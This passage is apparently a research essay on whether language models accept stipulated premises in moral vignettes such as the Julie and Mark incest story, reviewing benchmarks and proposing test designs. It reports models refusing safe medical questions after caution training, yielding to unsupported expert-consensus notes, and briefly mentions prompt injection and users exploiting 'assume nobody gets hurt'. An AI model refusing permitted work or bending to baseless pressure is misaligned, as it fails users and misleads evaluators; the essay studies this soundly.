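Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, set a harder task, in which the model had to accept a premise and combine it with something it already knew. For example, they told a model that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asked whether heavy rain helps cacti to grow. When the premise contradicted what the models knew, as it does here, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with what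 they knew, and between 60% and 75% when it was new to them but didn't contradict what they knew. In one example of a new premise, heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the model had to say whether heavy rain improves his health.

The case of Julie and Mark is more like Timmy's than like that of the expanding deserts. Most incest may do damage, but a story about two people who came to no harm doesn't contradict that. Julie and Mark are an exception to a general rule. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their beliefs when rules have exceptions, and found that they held on to their earlier beliefs against contrary evidence in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Letting one model, Qwen3-32B, think at length before answering suppressed this bias.

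Stronger models are often much better at logic puzzles that conflict with real-world beliefs. A syllogism can be valid even though its conclusion is false in the real world, and a model that judges by whether the conclusion is true will call it invalid. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that 12 of 14 models were less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 35.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 100% to 99.2%. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) reports nearly human consistency for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B on Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions.

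Models' clearest success is in following invented football rules. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) made up penalty shootouts in which, for example, a team scores by missing the net, and asked 14 models who had won. Two models trained to reason at length were right every time, and the others averaged about 90%.

These results are compatible with the failures on rain and cacti. The shootout prompt gives every rule explicitly, and the answer follows by counting. To judge whether Julie and Mark will be all right, a model has to combine the provisos with background knowledge about siblings, secrets and regret, without being told which parts of that knowledge to set aside. An explicit sentence such as "no harm ever results" would make the task more like the shootout.

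### Training that rewards caution

Safety training can make models treat safe requests as dangerous. *CLINIC* (2025), a healthcare benchmark, includes safe medical questions with alarming phrases such as "kill cancer cells". Some models refused to answer some of these questions. Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most cautious, and GPT-4o-mini was among the least. A word like "incest" could have the same effect, which would fit the *CORDA* finding that models resist a stated priority order when following it means killing a patient for his organs.

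An example from Sun and colleagues shows how a model can respond to possible harm instead of the question it was asked. GPT-4o had to check whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, which was that people can treat a toothache at home. The answer agreed, but it also recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model's learned knowledge, but training for caution would explain it equally well.

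Since an alarming word may trigger a refusal directly, a better test is whether training changes the probabilities that a model gives to bad outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about everyday events, such as whether somebody passes an exam. They asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, and scored each model by

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

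Fourteen models were classified as optimistic and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as pessimistic. This isn't evidence against the idea that caution training makes models expect harm, because the score used to classify them doesn't measure optimism. The score is P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it is positive whenever the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, and it stays the same if the two are swapped. A model that gives 70% to success and 50% to failure scores +20, and so does a model that gives 50% to success and 70% to failure.

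Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Skew fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models, so post-training changes how models assign probabilities, but not in a consistent direction. They also found that when a scenario stated a probability, every model repeated it exactly. Adding one favourable sentence, for example that a company's founder has ten years of experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points in the two models tested. A well-written proviso could presumably lower a model's estimate of harm in the same way.

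Yamin and colleagues suspect that post-training also makes models rely too heavily on remembered facts, because it rewards factual accuracy. They didn't test this in commercial models. Small models that they trained from scratch, without post-training, also handled counterfactual premises poorly, so post-training can't be the whole cause.

### A story or a user's own life?

A chatbot receives fictional stories, exam questions and confessions through the same text box. Somebody who writes about "a brother and sister I know" may be describing herself, which is a reason to consider what the story leaves out, such as whether the brother pressured her or whether she is writing because she is distressed.

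This explanation is plausible but almost untested. In the closest test, Cho and Koshiyama replaced "a person" in their scenarios with "you" or "your friend", and the result changed by less than 2 points in both models they tested. This suggests that models don't judge a user's prospects very differently from a stranger's, but the scenarios were about things like exams and business plans, where a user has little to hide. If the 2 points refer to Skew, the test would also miss any change that raised one probability and lowered the other equally. A model is more likely to recognise the classic wording of the Julie and Mark story as a psychology test than to mistake it for a confession, because that wording is so famous.

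### Missing a proviso without inferring harm

A model can also condemn the characters because a proviso had little effect on its answer. It has then judged something close to the story without the proviso, but it hasn't rejected the proviso or imagined a harm that the story leaves out.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this happens. The researchers took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour from earlier research and changed a few words, sometimes only a single letter, to greatly alter the meaning. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They had four models rate both sets, telling them that strange wording was not an error and that they should assume the behaviour had happened.

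| Original behaviour | Change | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Left children in a car on a hot day for two hours | "hours" becomes "seconds" | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| Lashed a pony with a whip | the whip becomes a blade of grass | −1.96 → −1.10 | −3.58 → −3.56 |
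| Set traps to kill stray cats | the cats become rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

Averaged over all 30 items, the rewording changed human ratings by 2.20 points. It changed the ratings of GPT-4o-mini by 0.42, GPT-3.5 by 0.75, Llama 3.1 70B by 1.18 and Centaur by 1.25. (Centaur is a version of Llama trained on millions of answers from psychology experiments.) The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original wording, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording.

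In the first three rows, the change removes most or all of the harm, as a proviso is supposed to do. GPT-4o-mini may have inferred a new harm, for instance that the elder didn't want a shave. But the prisoner example is hard to explain that way, because the change makes the behaviour worse and a model quick to suspect harm should have rated it lower. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning, which explains both the prisoner and beard examples.

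The experiment is limited because its four models were old or small even when the study came out, and the examples of rated behaviour in the prompts may have anchored the answers. GPT-4o-mini also rated most of the originals close to −4 or +4, though this left plenty of room to move towards zero. The results are a reason to check newer models, especially on new versions of famous stories. If a sentence is added to the Julie and Mark story, a model may respond mainly to the version that appeared hundreds of times in its training data.

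A model may also miss a proviso by misreading a negation. Julie and Mark "decide *not* to do it again", but a model that handles "not" badly may judge a couple who continue. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that people in 14 moral dilemmas "should" or "should not" do something. By a simple count of answers, four small models endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should". Under "should not", they rejected the prohibition, and so seemed to endorse the action, 77% of the time. People who read the answers found that this count overstated real endorsement but confirmed that the models were unstable. Most commercial models were steadier, though several still shifted substantially. The study shows that models can mishandle "not" in moral judgements, but the negation was in the question rather than the story, so it doesn't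 measure how often they would misread a proviso.

### Stipulation and testimony

If a model reads the provisos correctly and still thinks harm is likely, whether it is making a mistake depends on whether the provisos are stipulations or testimony. When a geometry problem begins "let ABC be a right-angled triangle", it makes no sense to suspect that the angle is really 89 degrees, because the sentence stipulates which triangle the problem is about. But a carpenter who says that the corner of a room is a right angle is giving testimony, and he may have measured badly.

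Testimony should change a belief only as far as the speaker is reliable. Imagine that 60% of real cases like Julie and Mark's are harmful. Those involved claim "no harm" in 50% of the harmful cases, because they are ashamed or afraid or haven't yet noticed the damage, and in 90% of the harmless ones. (The figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule,

P(harm | they claim "no harm") = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 0.45.

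Suppose that 60 of 100 cases are harmful, and that people claim no harm occurred in 30 of those and in 36 of the 40 harmless ones. Hearing the claim then lowers the probability of harm from 60% to about 45% (30 of 66). The probability stays above zero as long as people make the claim in some harmful cases.

If a test's author stipulates that there was no harm, the probability of harm is zero, whether or not the author is honest or well informed. The question is only about cases in which no harm occurs, so a reader who answers 45% has answered a question about siblings in a different scenario.

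The zero covers only the harm that the stipulation excludes, so a model can accept the stipulation and still object to the risk, as Cleo did. A model that reads the original story and predicts regret in ten years may be uncooperative, because the author's intention is clear enough, but it isn't making a logical mistake.

A model may also be unsure which kind of statement it is reading. If it gives 80% to "this is a test with a stipulation" and 20% to "this is a real person's claim", its overall probability of harm should be

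0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09.

A model can understand stipulations and still report a 9% chance of harm. A researcher would need to make clear that the case is hypothetical before treating that answer as a failure to accept the stipulation that no harm occurs.

### Human readers resist too

People also find it hard to keep what they know out of a story. In *Anomalies in real and counterfactual worlds* (2008), the psychologists Heather Ferguson and Anthony Sanford tracked readers' eyes as they read about imaginary situations, such as a world where cats are vegetarian. Knowledge of real cats interfered at first, and readers showed signs of difficulty when a family in that world fed its cat vegetables, although the story had made this the sensible choice. A moment later, they adjusted to the premise and had trouble with fish instead.

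*Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) adapted these materials for five language models. After a sentence about vegetarian cats, all five shifted towards "cabbages" and away from "fish", though one barely did so on the small original set of items. The earlier paper *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022) suggests that models with a firmer grasp of the real-world fact may be better at overriding it. If that holds for taboos, knowing a lot about the harm incest causes need not make a model worse at accepting a story in which it causes none.

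Philosophers have studied a more stubborn reaction, which they call imaginative resistance. An author can apparently make almost anything true in a story, including dragons and time travel, except a moral judgement that readers reject. Readers balk at Kendall Walton's example in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), a sentence in which a woman does the right thing by killing her baby because it was a girl. David Hume had noticed something similar in 1757.

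One explanation is that readers can't accept the author's moral claim. Brian Weatherson argues in *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004) that moral facts depend on more basic facts about what happens. Once an author has described a killing, the description settles whether it was wrong, and adding a sentence can't change that. Tamar Gendler argues in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000) that readers are unwilling to accept the claim, because they suspect the author wants them to apply the story's judgement to the real world.

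Neither Weatherson's account nor Gendler's gives a reader much reason to reject "nobody was harmed" in the story of Julie and Mark, since the sentence describes what happened and doesn't judge it. On Weatherson's account, a reader could resist it if the story also described Julie crying for years, but the story describes two contented people. Gendler's account comes closer, because a reader may refuse to grant that nobody was harmed if they sense that they will then have to concede something about real incest. A model trained to avoid endorsing harmful behaviour might refuse in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

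### When should a model stay doubtful?

An assistant that talks to the public mostly deals in testimony. If a user writes that she and her brother slept together and that nobody was hurt, a 45% chance of harm is far too high to ignore. Let *L* be the cost of overlooking real harm and *C* the cost of unnecessary caution. Caution is the better choice if

0.45 × *L* > 0.55 × *C*,

that is, if overlooking harm is more than about 1.2 times as bad. For someone who may be under pressure from a relative, it is probably many times as bad. An assistant that believed whatever its prompt asserted would also be easy to manipulate. Sun and colleagues warn that blindly following the context could expose a model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

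*Position* (2025), a paper on health advice, argues that overly cautious answers can hurt vulnerable people, including those with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone already tormented by a harmless past event involving her brother gains nothing from a list of ways it might have damaged her. An assistant that doubts the event was harmless can avoid some of this harm by asking how she and her brother feel about it now, rather than condemning them.

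In a test, the case for accepting the premise is much stronger. The researcher wants to know how the model judges an act that does no harm, and a model that judges a harmful act instead leaves that question unanswered. The ability to reason from a premise also matters outside moral psychology. A law student told to assume that a contract is valid won't learn what follows from it by disputing the signature, and a doctor who asks what would follow if a scan were clear doesn't need to hear that scans can be wrong.

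A model can accept a premise when it judges a hypothetical case without acting on that premise in the real world. It can agree that Julie and Mark came to no harm, judge the case on that basis, and still respond with concern when a user describes a similar experience with her own brother. This distinction is a reply to the main objection to accepting the stipulation, which is that users could exploit it by adding "assume that nobody gets hurt" to a dangerous request.

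## How should a model be asked whether it accepts the stipulation?

A researcher should ask about each possible harm separately, on a graded scale, in a copy of the conversation that doesn't yet contain a verdict. She should then ask the same questions about comparison stories for which she knows the right answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test for language models, so this design is a proposal. It rests partly on studies which often found that changing a question's format greatly changed a model's moral answers.

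### Recall, belief, risk and real cases

A researcher who wants to know whether a model believes that Julie and Mark's relationship will be unharmed can easily ask a slightly different question by accident.

| What the question measures | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Recall | "According to the story, do Julie and Mark feel closer or less close after that night?" |
| Belief within the story | "Given the story, how likely is it that Julie and Mark's relationship will ever suffer because of that night?" |
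| Risk at the time of the act | "Consider only what Julie and Mark knew when they made their decision. How likely was it then that their relationship would suffer?" |
| Expectation about real cases | "Of 100 real pairs of adult siblings who chose to have sex once, in how many would the relationship suffer because of it?" |

The recall question is a comprehension check, like "What does the story say about contraception?" A model can answer it by copying from the text, and Sun and colleagues found that such copying hardly depends on what the model believes. A model could therefore report correctly that the siblings feel closer without believing that they are unharmed, and still put the chance of later damage at 55%.

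Only the belief question is an acceptance check. The questions about risk and real cases are there because a model that thinks the siblings took a terrible chance may otherwise express that view in its answer about belief. The answers could look like this (all figures are invented, and the last three columns are out of 100):

| | Recall | Belief | Risk | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the outcome but sees a high risk | Correct | 2 | 55 | 60 |
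| Remembers the story but doubts it | Correct | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Missed a detail | Wrong | 50 | 55 | 60 |

The gap between the belief and real-cases ratings roughly measures how far the story moved the model from its general expectation. The gap is 58 points in the first row and only 5 in the second. A belief rating of 55 contradicts the text only if the author has added that no harm ever results.

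The prompt should begin with something like "This is a hypothetical case. Assume that everything the text says about it is true." Otherwise, the model may consider that a real person could be describing her own life. These instructions shouldn't mention harm, because that would hint at the answer.

### One item for each harm

Royzman and colleagues asked their students about the relationship and about bad consequences in general. A general question doesn't show which consequence the respondent has in mind, so the model should get a separate item for each kind of harm. Each item needs two exactly opposite wordings, and the model rates one of them from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

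| Harm | Statement that there is harm | Statement that there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Julie becomes pregnant as a result of that night. | Julie does not become pregnant as a result of that night. |
| Damage to the relationship | At some point, their relationship suffers because of that night. | Their relationship never suffers because of that night. |
| Harm to family | At some point, a member of their family suffers because of that night. | No member of their family ever suffers because of that night. |
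| Burden of secrecy | At some point, keeping the secret distresses Julie or Mark. | Keeping the secret never distresses Julie or Mark. |
| Doubtful consent | Julie or Mark agreed because of pressure from the other. | Neither agreed because of pressure from the other. |
| Weakening a general rule | What they did makes other people less likely to respect the rule against incest. | What they did does not make other people less likely to respect the rule against incest. |
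| Any harm | At some point, somebody is worse off because of that night. | Nobody is ever worse off because of that night. |

The last item is a check on the others. If a member of the family suffers, somebody is worse off, so a model that gives 30 to the family item and 5 to "somebody is worse off" has given inconsistent answers. It may have learned to repeat "nobody was harmed" about this famous story without applying it to anyone in particular.

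The reverse pattern can be perfectly consistent. Imagine that a model gives each of the six specific items a 10% chance. If the six always occur together, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they never occur together, it is 60%. If they are independent, it is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

A model can think each harm is unlikely and still think there is almost a 50% chance that something goes wrong. This is a good reason to ask it whether anything goes wrong, as well as about each specific harm.

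### Scales, labels and the word "not"

A model asked a yes-or-no question about harm gives the same "no" whether it puts the chance of harm at 5% or 45%. Its answer can also contradict its own explanation. In the study by Elkins and Chun, models had to agree or disagree with a proposed action and then explain themselves. People read 102 of the replies that a simple count treated as endorsing the action and found that 39 (38%) did not endorse it. In a wider sample of 198 replies, 26 gave reasoning that contradicted the stated decision.

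The researcher should therefore use the 0–100 scale and also let the model answer "the text does not settle this". If she collects explanations, people should read at least a sample of them. When Elkins and Chun used GPT-4o-mini to label explanations, it matched the human labels 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal, which a yes-or-no format also hides.

Another problem with lettered options is that the labels themselves can affect a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. Changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", changed 19.8% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the most stable of the four models in that comparison, and 53.2% of those from Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.1 70B gave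 the same answer in all 16 formats they tried for only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

A preference for one label can even look like a moral preference. In an earlier study's version of these dilemmas, "Case 1" was the option that saved the larger group about three times out of four. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" regardless of what it described therefore seemed to favor saving more lives. Oh and Demberg fixed this by balancing which option came first.

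The models tested are old, and the dilemmas had no clear answer. When one option killed nobody, the models were highly accurate in every format. Format probably matters most when the text leaves the answer open, as the original story of Julie and Mark does. Asking for a number avoids the problem of labels, but a model might favour high numbers, so 100 should mean "certainly false" in half the runs.

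The paired wordings guard against a model that tends to agree with whatever statement it reads. Let *h* be the model's real estimate of harm, and suppose that it adds *a* points to every statement. It then rates the harm statement at *p*₊ = *h* + *a* and the opposite statement at *p*₋ = (100 − *h*) + *a*. Solving for the two unknowns gives

*h* = ½ (*p*₊ + 100 − *p*₋) and *a* = ½ (*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 100).

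For example, ratings of 40 and 80 give an estimate of 30 for harm and 10 for the tendency to agree. (The second formula is half of the Skew score that Cho and Koshiyama read as optimism.)

The correction fails for a model that overlooks the word "not". Such a model gives both statements the same rating, so the formula puts harm at 50 whatever the model believes. The researcher has to look at the two ratings as well as the average, and test the items on a story that makes clear whether harm occurred.

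Elkins and Chun found that small models respond much like this to "should" and "should not", but their prompts negated the proposed action rather than the facts of the case. Agreement between different models also fell from 73% to 59% when the statement contained "not". A test of whether a model misreads "nobody suffers" would have to change what happens in the story.

### Before or after the verdict?

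If the model rates harm before it gives a verdict, the statements about pregnancy, distress and pressure may lead it to condemn the siblings for a danger it would not otherwise have considered. If it first gives the verdict "wrong", that word is already in the text when it rates harm, and a high rating is the natural way to justify it.

No study appears to have tested both orders with an acceptance check on a model. The nearest evidence is about explanations. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each decide who was at fault in posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

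On 100 unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when a model had to explain before giving its verdict instead of after. Repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed in only 8.3% of cases. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use to set a model's role, changed 22.5% of verdicts.

On a larger sample that included reworded posts, structured formats agreed on 67.6% of verdicts, but only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three formats compared. Verdicts are probably more stable than this, because one of the three formats was apparently an open-ended prompt without instructions, and another model had to sort the free-form replies into verdicts. When two people checked 59 of these classifications, one agreed with 47.5% and the other with 55.9%.

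Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were also affected, changing 19.4% of their verdicts overall. All of these models are now old, and everyday quarrels are more ambiguous than a story with stipulations. The results show that order can matter a great deal, but not which order more accurately reflects what a model believes about harm.

Asking for verdicts and harm ratings in separate conversations prevents either answer from affecting the other. But the researcher then can't match each verdict with a belief. If the model condemns the siblings in half the verdict runs and predicts estrangement in half the belief runs, she can't tell whether the two responses tend to occur together.

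Pairing each verdict with the expectation of harm from the same run matters more when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Such a model may dwell on the siblings' parents in one run and on their freedom to choose in another. Its expectation of harm can then differ from run to run, and the researcher needs to know which expectation accompanied which verdict. A model that answers immediately does the same computation on every run, and its answers differ only because of the random draw at the end, so pairing adds little.

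### Forking the conversation

A fork is a copy of a conversation, continued with a different question, so that one answer cannot affect another. It recovers the pairing while keeping the belief questions apart from each other. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model the introductory sentence and the story, and save the conversation at that point.
2. Make one copy for each belief item, and one more copy for the verdict.
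3. When the model has given its verdict, save that conversation too, and make another copy of it for each belief item.

The copies in step 2 contain no verdict, so the model can't be defending one. Each copy in step 3 contains a particular verdict but no answers to other belief items. Psychologists can't separate the questions this way with people, who may remember their verdict even after the four weeks that Royzman and colleagues allowed.

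Suppose that the average rating for damage to the relationship is 30 before the verdict and 50 after the verdict "wrong" (invented figures). The extra 20 points may be a justification of the verdict. But if the model wrote out its reasoning first, the runs that ended in "wrong" may be the ones in which that reasoning already included estrangement, which could also explain the higher rating.

A researcher can test whether a model's verdict affects its harm ratings by writing the verdict herself. She inserts "It was wrong" as the model's own answer in a random half of the copies of the conversation, and "It was acceptable" in the other half. If the harm ratings then differ, the inserted verdict caused the difference. This works only if she can edit the model's side of the conversation, and a model may react oddly to an answer it would never have given.

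If a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher could also fork the response after the reasoning and before the verdict. This would keep the pairing without a stated verdict in the text. But the reasoning often contains the verdict already, and some companies don't give researchers access to the reasoning.

Forking also doesn't stop a question from suggesting harm to the model. Asking a fresh copy whether the secret distresses Mark may lead it to consider his distress for the first time. If it then infers harm, the inference is sincere but played no part in the verdict. Indirect tests are needed to find an inference the model had already made when it reached its verdict.

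The number of runs is manageable. Seven items, each in two wordings and asked about belief, risk and real cases, require 42 copies per story. With four stories and 50 runs of each copy, one model gives 8,400 short answers, not counting those from copies made after the verdict.

### Comparison stories

A rating of 45 for damage to the relationship is hard to interpret on its own, because the model may not fully accept the story's stipulation or may give middling ratings to everything. Three comparison stories help distinguish these possibilities.

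One check keeps the original story and adds a stated harm: "Within a year, Mark becomes depressed about that night, and he and Julie stop speaking." The text now says that harm occurred, so the model's rating should be close to 100. If it stays at 45, the question isn't measuring what the model takes from the text.

A control version attaches the same provisos to an ordinary act. Julie and Mark decide that it would be interesting and fun to go paragliding. They fly with an instructor and carry a reserve parachute as well, just to be safe. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a special secret that makes them feel closer. If the model also predicts that this will damage their relationship, its predictions may be a response to the secrecy or the happy ending rather than the taboo.

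One version adds an explicit denial of harm to the original story: "Nobody is harmed by what Julie and Mark did, then or at any later time. This includes Julie, Mark, their family and everyone else." The denial has to cover everyone, unlike those that Stanley and colleagues used. The rating should be 0 for every item except the one about pressure, because a person can give in to pressure without coming to harm. Ratings of risk at the time can stay high.

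Here is how two models might rate the chance that the relationship suffers (invented figures):

| Story | Fills gaps in the story | Rejects the stipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 45 |
| Stated harm | 98 | 98 |
| Paragliding | 5 | 5 |
| Explicit denial | 2 | 40 |

The two models look identical on the original story alone. The paragliding story shows that both expect damage because of the taboo. They differ only when the text explicitly states that nobody is harmed, which one model accepts while the other still expects harm.

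The added sentences can affect a model for reasons unrelated to what they state. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, before unrelated moral questions. Unpleasant anecdotes made Llama 3.2 3B over 30% less likely to choose the action that follows a moral rule, even when the right choice was clear. Neutral and pleasant anecdotes also made this model less likely to choose that action. Compared with neutral anecdotes, unpleasant ones lowered the likelihood by at most a little over 10% in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any text at all.

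GPT-4.1 was much steadier, and its judgements of other people's behaviour did not change significantly. The problem may therefore be small in the strongest current models, but it is easy to guard against. Each addition should have a counterpart of similar length that is unrelated to the act. The counterpart to the explicit denial could be two sentences about the weather and the train home. The counterpart to the stated harm should be equally sad, such as an old school friend falling ill and moving away.

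The denial of harm should also come from the narrator, because a careful reader may doubt it as testimony if Julie says it. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to the storyteller's account, the share of verdicts that blamed only the storyteller rose by 1.9 points. That effect is small, and the line claims innocence rather than harmlessness. The narrator's point of view should also stay the same across all the stories, because retelling the Reddit posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts.

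Because the original story is famous, the researcher should rerun the whole set with new names, setting and wording.

### Why insisting doesn't help

If a model rates the chance of damage at 45, telling it that no harm was done and asking again may produce a misleading answer. Royzman and colleagues found that this kind of reply changed what students would say far more than what they believed.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models two-option questions about facts and morals, with and without a note claiming, without evidence, that experts or a large majority favoured one option. On moral questions, strongly worded notes changed 37.1% of the answers that the benchmark counted as right and 36.8% of those it counted as wrong. On factual questions, notes favouring the right answer worked more often (40.2%) than notes favouring the wrong one (31.8%).

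Kim and Flanigan's data give less support than they seem to for the conclusion that models can't tell good pressure from bad in moral matters. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the split between its "right" and "wrong" answers is arbitrary, and notes should change both at about the same rate. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%, so the questions may not have had answers that a model could work out.

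Models often changed a moral answer because a note told them what others thought, and this simpler result is the one that matters for an acceptance check. Among answers that began as right, the rate ranged from about 10% for Llama 3.1 70B and 13% for GPT-4o to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. None of these is a current leading model, so newer ones need their own test.

Having the models reason briefly in writing before answering made matters worse, raising the average rate from 37.1% to 50.7%. Kim and Flanigan had a model classify 250 pieces of reasoning from moral questions on which a misleading note had succeeded, and about 82% used the note's claim as part of the argument. A model that writes "since nobody was harmed, their relationship is fine" after the researcher has insisted that no harm occurred may be doing the same thing.

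In these experiments, the note came before the question. Disputing an answer the model has already given applies a different kind of pressure, which Kim and Flanigan leave for future work. The content also differs, because "Experts prefer option B" gives a model little reason to change its mind, while "no harm was done" can be a legitimate clarification of the story. A model that accepts the clarification may be behaving correctly, but its second answer alone doesn't show whether it has accepted a premise or given in to pressure.

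A researcher can test whether a model is following the text by using the story with stated harm, in which Mark is depressed and the siblings no longer speak. When the researcher replies, "But no harm was done," the model should point out that this is false. If it instead lowers its rating from 98 to 20, its agreement that the harmless version involves no harm is very weak evidence that it accepts the stipulation.

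It is safer to put the stipulation in the story, before the model has answered anything, and to ask each question once. Telling the model to resist pressure is a poor substitute. Kim and Flanigan's instruction not to follow a consensus unless the evidence supported it reduced both kinds of change by more than half. But an author's stipulation also comes without evidence, so a model given that instruction might reject the stipulation.

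## How can a harm inference be found when the model does not state it?

A researcher can look for an unstated harm inference by having the model continue the story, changing a proviso to see whether the verdict changes, reading what the model writes before the verdict, or examining its internal activity. Direct questions can suggest a harm that the model had not considered. These methods avoid that problem, but each can give a positive result when the model has inferred no harm.

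All four methods are best treated as proposals for harmless-taboo scenarios, because the studies behind them used trolley problems, questionnaires and everyday requests. Tak and colleagues came closest when they altered the internal activity of models judging a man who eats his dead dog, but they added disgust and did not try to remove a belief in harm.

### Letting the model finish the story

The researcher gives the model the story of Julie and Mark in a fresh conversation and asks it to continue the story over the next ten years. The prompt doesn't mention harm or ask for a verdict. After 200 runs, people read the continuations and record every harm that the text attributes to the night in France. They would count Mark failing to keep a girlfriend because he is hiding something from her, but not Mark losing his job in a recession.

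The readers should also note whether each harm contradicts the original, like Ana's objection, or fills a gap, like Ben's.

Stories usually need trouble, so a model may add some to any story. The researcher needs an equally dramatic story without a taboo for comparison. For example, Julie and Mark win €200,000 on a shared lottery ticket in France, give it all to a hospital the same night, and keep this as a special secret that makes them feel closer. They could regret the gift too, or their parents could find out and be furious. The researcher replaces every reference to the sex or the money with "what happened in France" so that the readers don't know which story they are scoring.

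Suppose that 140 of the 200 taboo continuations contain a harm, compared with 60 of the 200 lottery continuations (invented figures). The difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 4.6 points.

A model that accepts that the siblings come to no harm should produce a difference near zero.

The main confound is literary convention. Incest has ended badly in fiction since *Oedipus Rex*, and a model may write a tragic ending because authors do, even if it would estimate a 5% chance of harm to this couple. The lottery story doesn't control for that. Asking for a plain list of the main events in the siblings' lives should reduce the convention's influence. If the difference then falls from 40 points to 5, the convention accounted for most of it.

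Refusals also make it hard to measure how often a model adds harm, because a model trained to be cautious may decline to continue a story about incest. If it refuses in 60 of 200 runs and adds harm in 98 of the other 140, the rate is 70% among the completed runs. The refused stories might or might not have included harm, so the rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 49% (98 of 200) to 79% (158 of 200).

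### Changing one proviso at a time

A researcher can also leave harm out of the questions entirely and watch the verdict. She removes one proviso, or replaces it with a stronger one, and reruns the story many times. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Version of the story | Share of "wrong" verdicts |
|---|---|
| Original | 90% |
| No mention of contraception | 97% |
| Both siblings are permanently infertile | 90% |
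| At eighty, they are still close and have never regretted it | 72% |

It is tempting to read the rise from 90% to 97% as evidence that the model was worried about pregnancy all along. A simple model of the verdict shows why that doesn't follow. Let *V* be the strength of the condemnation, *h* the probability of harm that the model assigns to a version of the story, *w* the weight it gives to harm, and *b* everything else that affects the verdict:

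*V* = *b* + *wh*.

Removing the contraception changes the verdict by

*V*(removed) − *V*(original) = *w* × [*h*(removed) − *h*(original)].

If this change is positive, the model gives harm some weight and expects more of it without contraception. But the change depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, so a rise in *h* from 0 to 50% moves the verdict as much as a rise from 30% to 80%. The verdict is sensitive to harm in both cases, but the model inferred harm in the original story, despite the proviso, only in the second. A large rise can even suggest that the model had accepted the proviso, since removing it made such a difference.

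Strengthening a proviso is more informative. If condemnation falls when the scenario adds that the siblings are still close at eighty, *h* must have been higher in the original, and therefore above zero, because a probability can't be negative. In the table, the original precautions had already dealt with pregnancy, but expected damage to the relationship still added to the condemnation.

This reasoning assumes that *b* stays the same, but the edits can easily change it. Deleting the contraception makes the siblings look reckless, and a model may condemn recklessness as a trait. To check for this, the researcher can make the same deletion in a story about two unrelated students. If condemnation rises equally there, the researcher has learned little about incest. The line about old age has the opposite effect, making the siblings more likeable. A version in which they both still play chess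 at eighty adds some of the same warmth without denying any harm.

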